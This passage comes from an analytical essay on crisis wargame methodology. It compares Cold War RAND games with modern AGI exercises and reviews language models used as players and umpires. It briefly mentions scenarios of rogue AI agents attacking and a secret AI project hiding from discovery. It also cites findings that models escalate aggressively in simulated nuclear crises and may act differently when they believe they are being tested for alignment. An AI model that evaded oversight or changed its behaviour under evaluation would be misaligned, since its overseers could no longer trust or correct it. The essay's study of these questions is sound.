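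The group can also set the odds together. In a method that Epstein takes from a guide by Mouat, everyone present privately estimates the odds that an action will succeed, all reveal their estimates at once, and the median becomes the odds. Suppose five people give a secret AI project a 10, 20, 30, 70 and 80 per cent chance of staying hidden. The facilitator rolls against 30 per cent, so the project will probably be discovered. The estimates also show that the group was split into two camps, which may be more useful to a researcher than the result of the roll.

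### Three RAND games and their structures

The structure of a game can influence the players as much as the umpire does. Averch and Lavin studied this with three games, set between 1966 and 1969, about crises in Europe between the United States (Blue) and the Soviet Union (Red). Jones designed the procedures, which changed from game to game as the organisers corrected faults.

| | North Flank | Central Front | South Flank |
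|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Two successive afternoons | Five successive mornings | Two weeks, with the teams meeting on alternate mornings |
| How teams planned | About an hour in separate rooms, then a joint seminar where both revealed their plans | In separate rooms at the same time, with plans sent only to Control | In turn, with Blue divided into a political and a military section |
| Main faults | Teams had no time to agree and knew each other's plans | Little time for research; players disliked being bound by old plans when the clock jumped | Blue's military section had a filtered view of Red, and its political section got military facts too slowly |

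In the last two games, the organisers made the teams send messages to each other through Control and allowed no private talks between ambassadors. A team that received a diplomatic note had little chance to find out what the sender meant, so it tended to read a note without a military move as a sign of weakness. Both teams therefore sent an explanatory note with every military action. Their threats were mostly general warnings about the risk of wider war. They avoided specific ultimatums, partly because the other side could easily dismiss an ultimatum as talk.

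This also affected the pace. Real governments can wait while they learn each other's intentions, but teams that waited in the games often lost their best options. Blue usually began with small steps, and Red matched each one. After a few exchanges, Blue decided that more small steps were pointless and escalated sharply without further testing Red's intentions. Red wanted only modest gains and seemed willing to back down once it was clear how much Blue would risk, but Blue had trouble making that clear. Matching the opponent's last move was also easy for players who did not know how Soviet leaders thought, because it required no judgement about either side.

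Control played every other country and knew both teams' plans. Averch and Lavin found that it could reasonably describe an important third country only as silent or wavering. In the South Flank game, Control told Blue that one such country had not answered Blue's note, and told Red that the country was wavering. When Red then told Control that it was willing to accept Blue's terms, Control changed the country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. The rest of that confrontation resulted from the umpires' decision, so an analyst could not treat it as evidence of Soviet stubbornness.

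According to the study, differences in game structure sometimes determine the effect of threats and the pace of escalation. The three games can't establish this, because they also had different crises and durations, and some people played in more than one. Averch and Lavin also report similar behaviour in all three. Their evidence better supports an effect of the narrow channel between the teams, which all the games shared. They thought the setting explained part of the escalation, though, because both superpowers had so much prestige at stake in Europe.

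Analysts of the Cold War games could at least compare them with real crises. The Soviet Union did not put pressure on Berlin during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as it might have done if it had been matching American moves. This gave the analysts reason to think that matching was more common in the games than in history. Analysts of AGI games have no comparable event. They can learn something from the AI incidents of 2026 about how long a company takes to discover what its agents have done, but nothing about how governments behave when a rival is weeks from superintelligence.

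One of the study's remedies would suit modern games. If an actor without a team becomes decisive, Control can assign it a player mid-game and give that player only the information the actor would have. For example, when a start-up in Intelligence Rising is about to make the winning discovery, a spare facilitator could take over the company and decide whom to tell.

### Debriefs

Bloomfield considered the critique one of the most valuable parts of POLEX II, but thought it had to serve two purposes at once. The participants needed to analyse their strategies, and they also needed a "collective catharsis" after what could be a traumatic experience. Many found the three-hour critique too short. They suggested that each team first meet alone to read the secret messages it had missed and decide what to ask the other side. Bloomfield liked the idea, but feared that the teams might smooth over their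 internal disagreements before anyone could examine them.

Players in RAND's AGI exercises probably have fewer complaints after a two-hour game with no opponent or umpire to blame. The facilitator asks them to reassess their first response, and analysts later compare notes from different runs. Because every group reviews the same prepared events, their answers are easier to compare than those from critiques of free-form games, which each take their own course.

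The question is weak because players answer it at the end of Robot Insurgency, when they know that rogue AI agents carried out the attack. A group that says it should have approached China sooner may have found a flaw in its reasoning, or it may be judging an uncertain decision by information it did not have at the time. RAND could tell these apart by asking players between turns to write down who they think is responsible and how sure they are. Jones was wary of such questions because they can change the perceptions that the analyst wants to record. He also feared players would feel observed "like white mice in a maze", so he preferred to wait for the critique. Waiting makes sense in a game lasting several days, but here the second briefing would distort players' memories more than a single written question would.

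### What the records can support

POLEX II left a good record, and a fuller one than readers have for the modern exercises. The teams made all their moves in writing, each team's messages were numbered, a game historian sat beside the umpires, and participants answered a questionnaire afterwards.

| Exercise | Basis of the published findings | What readers cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Notes by dedicated notetakers, compiled across four runs | Most individual arguments, and the effect of each edit to the scenario |
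| FlowGPT exercises | One summary of three sessions | Differences between the countries |
| Ottawa workshop | A report on seven discussions | How many participants shared each concern |
| Intelligence Rising | Standard forms for 17 of 43 games, some client reports, and facilitators' memories | Counts of most events, and the rulings behind them |
| AI Futures exercise | The organisers' summary and accounts by participants | The full rules, the rulings, and how often each outcome occurred |

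Repeated runs of the same scenario provide the best of this evidence. Jones did not think free-form games could be strictly compared, because returning players have learned from the last game and new players bring different ideas. But he accepted a looser comparison, in which an analyst can count how often a development recurs, or check whether a proposed measure survives several games, provided the participants agree that it is relevant outside the game.

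RAND's reports come close to this, although four runs is a small sample. If only half of all groups would raise a given concern, there is a 6 per cent chance that four groups in a row will raise it. With ten runs, as in Shenk and colleagues' report on Viral Uplift, the chance that every group will raise it is 0.1 per cent. Small edits to the scenario between runs make it harder to explain why two groups differed, but they make agreement slightly more convincing, because it didn't depend on one exact wording. More runs can't correct an error that appears in every version of the scenario.

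The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have seen far more games than any player, but they are recalling events that resulted partly from their own rulings. Dramatic endings are also easier to remember than dull ones. It would help if organisers followed Epstein's recommendation to state how many rulings each conclusion rests on. The facilitators report that no team accepted an offer to delay its final deployment. If a third of teams were willing to wait, five refusals in a row would still happen 13 per cent of the time, but 40 in a row would be almost impossible. According to the study, facilitators made the offer in almost every game, but readers would need a count of the games in which a team got that far to judge how strong the finding is.

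Participants' posts are the least systematic source. People choose whether to write, are more likely to do so after a memorable session, and saw the game from only one seat. A post can establish that something happened once, or describe a ruling the organisers left out of their summary, but it can't show how common either is. One POLEX II participant saw a more general difficulty in passing on the insights to somebody who had not played. Jones's answer was to report only conclusions the players agreed with. This guards against an analyst misunderstanding the game, but players who went through the same vivid story can also agree on something false.

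### Preparation or controlled research

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what a game is for. Jones saw free-form games as a way to discover problems and educate the people who might have to deal with them. He distinguished education from training, which assumes that somebody already knows the correct response. Nobody knows the correct response to a rogue AI, so the AGI exercises can educate officials but not train them. Officials can learn what the questions are, get to know one another, and find out which plans are missing. A game that gives a minister one good question is useful even if no other group would have thought of that question.

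But Jones also warned against games that organisers run to demonstrate a solution they have already chosen. A sponsor who wants to test a plan must be prepared to see it fail in the game. If Control steers the game enough, it will reach the desired ending, and people will then cite that ending as proof.

Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, argued that free-form games were not scientific, because nobody could replicate them and they produced no tangible research results. They also objected to games with rigid rules, because players usually could not explore anything the designers had left out. Their compromise was a game for one person at a computer, with only partly fixed rules.

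Organisers had already considered controlled comparisons of free-form games. After POLEX II, Bloomfield planned to have another research organisation repeat the game, preferably while a round table discussed the same problem as a control. This would have tested his claim that an opponent adds something a conversation lacks. In 1990, RAND tried to make crisis games suitable for research. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a design that included a system for recording play and let researchers change an important variable and run the game again. Jones took part in similar work. *A Design for War Prevention Games*, which he wrote with Kahan and Darilek, proposed using databases to refine hypotheses about policy, so he evidently did not think free play ruled out systematic study.

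In recent experimental wargames, researchers give many groups the same crisis, change one feature for some of them, and compare the groups' decisions. In AGI exercises, this method could answer questions about how people make decisions. RAND could randomly split its groups in two, tell one half in turn 1 that China was responsible and the other half that the attacker was unknown, and compare how many in each half recommended military action. The groups would have to be similar, and RAND would need far more than four of them, but it has already run hundreds of sessions across its scenarios.

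In the format Smith and colleagues use, the second turn is the same whatever the group recommends, so running more groups would not show whether military action was a good idea. They hope that trends across many runs will eventually let them judge which policies are best. Counting recommendations can identify the most popular policy, but to call it the best, RAND would need separate evidence about what it would lead to. An umpire could supply consequences, but the result would then depend on the umpire's beliefs about AGI. Controlled research is most useful for studying how people choose, while discovery is a better aim when exploring what AGI will do.

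### Language models as players and umpires

Crisis games require hours or days of experienced people's time. Averch and Lavin's games took five to a dozen players, plus three or four organisers for two to four weeks. Language models can reduce the time people must spend, and organisers have begun to use them in nearly every role.

Snow Globe, the system that Brennan and colleagues describe, can advise players, act as their allies or opponents, write injects, adjudicate, and play whole games without people. It accepts moves in plain language, whereas most earlier automated games limited players to a fixed set of actions. In April 2025, the researchers tested it as an adviser in a game with six people. Each participant picked an assistant with a temperament such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Strategist, and used it to look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

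Participants rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Presumably only four of the six participants answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All respondents agreed that the assistant seemed accurate, but their impressions don't verify its accuracy, and only one participant ever asked it for its sources. The game is evidence that officials may enjoy working with such a tool, but it can't show that they made better decisions, because no group played without assistants. The system's chat logs are an advantage because they preserve what each player asked and when, which notetakers can easily miss.

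Models used as players may have habits that their instructions do not remove. An early version of Snow Globe ran on Mistral 7B, a small model that often favoured negotiation even when its assigned character should not have. Other experiments have found the opposite tendency. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises, summarises a 2024 experiment that compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The models were much more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and failed to respond to differences between opponents. This last failure matters a great deal in a format whose main strength is the human adversary.

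*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments in which models chose from 27 prepared actions over a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at first, and none later de-escalated. Some escalated far more than others, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. These models are now old, so the exact results may not apply to current ones. But *AI Arms and Influence* found that newer models resembled their predecessors from the same companies in how ruthless or cooperative they were. An organiser who switches from one company's model to another's may therefore unintentionally change a country's foreign policy in the game.

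Direct comparisons of models with people are still rare. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of options that human MBA participants had received in four simulations, and had the models justify each choice. The comparison is fair, but players can't invent moves when they must choose from a list, and business students are a poor substitute for a cabinet. A model may also behave differently if it treats the game as a safety test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

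Using models as umpires creates a different problem. Brennan and colleagues regard a model's tendency to make things up as an advantage in a wargame, because an umpire has to invent events that nobody planned. A regional expert can object if an invented event is absurd in a game about a border dispute, but there may be nobody who can recognize an absurd event in a game about AGI.

Epstein measured how consistent such umpires are. He used nine games of an exercise about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, with scripted players and fixed die rolls, so that only the rulings could vary. For each of 378 actions, the umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every action twice. When the models could only adjust a number from the rulebook, their second rulings changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When they set the number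 freely, as Jones's umpires would have done, their second rulings changed 14 to 16 per cent. An outcome changes only if the roll falls between the old target and the new one, so a change in 15 per cent of outcomes means that the targets moved by about three points on average. A player's odds therefore shifted by roughly 15 percentage points when the same model judged the same action again.

A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook would have produced. The total number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other, but these don't cancel out in a crisis game, where a failed peace offer doesn't make up for a successful attack. The spread of the judges' estimates did not show which rulings were fragile. This is a disappointing result for Mouat's method, although a panel of people might do better.

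The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein is affiliated with the Long Game Project, which created the exercise. It measures consistency, not accuracy, and a rulebook can give the same wrong answer every time. Epstein found no earlier study that compared these methods with everything else held fixed, so human umpires may be just as erratic. Rerunning a model costs little, however, so organisers could check their own games by giving several models the moves from a finished session and rerunning the rulings under fast and slow forecasts of AI progress. They could then tell readers which findings depended on the forecast.
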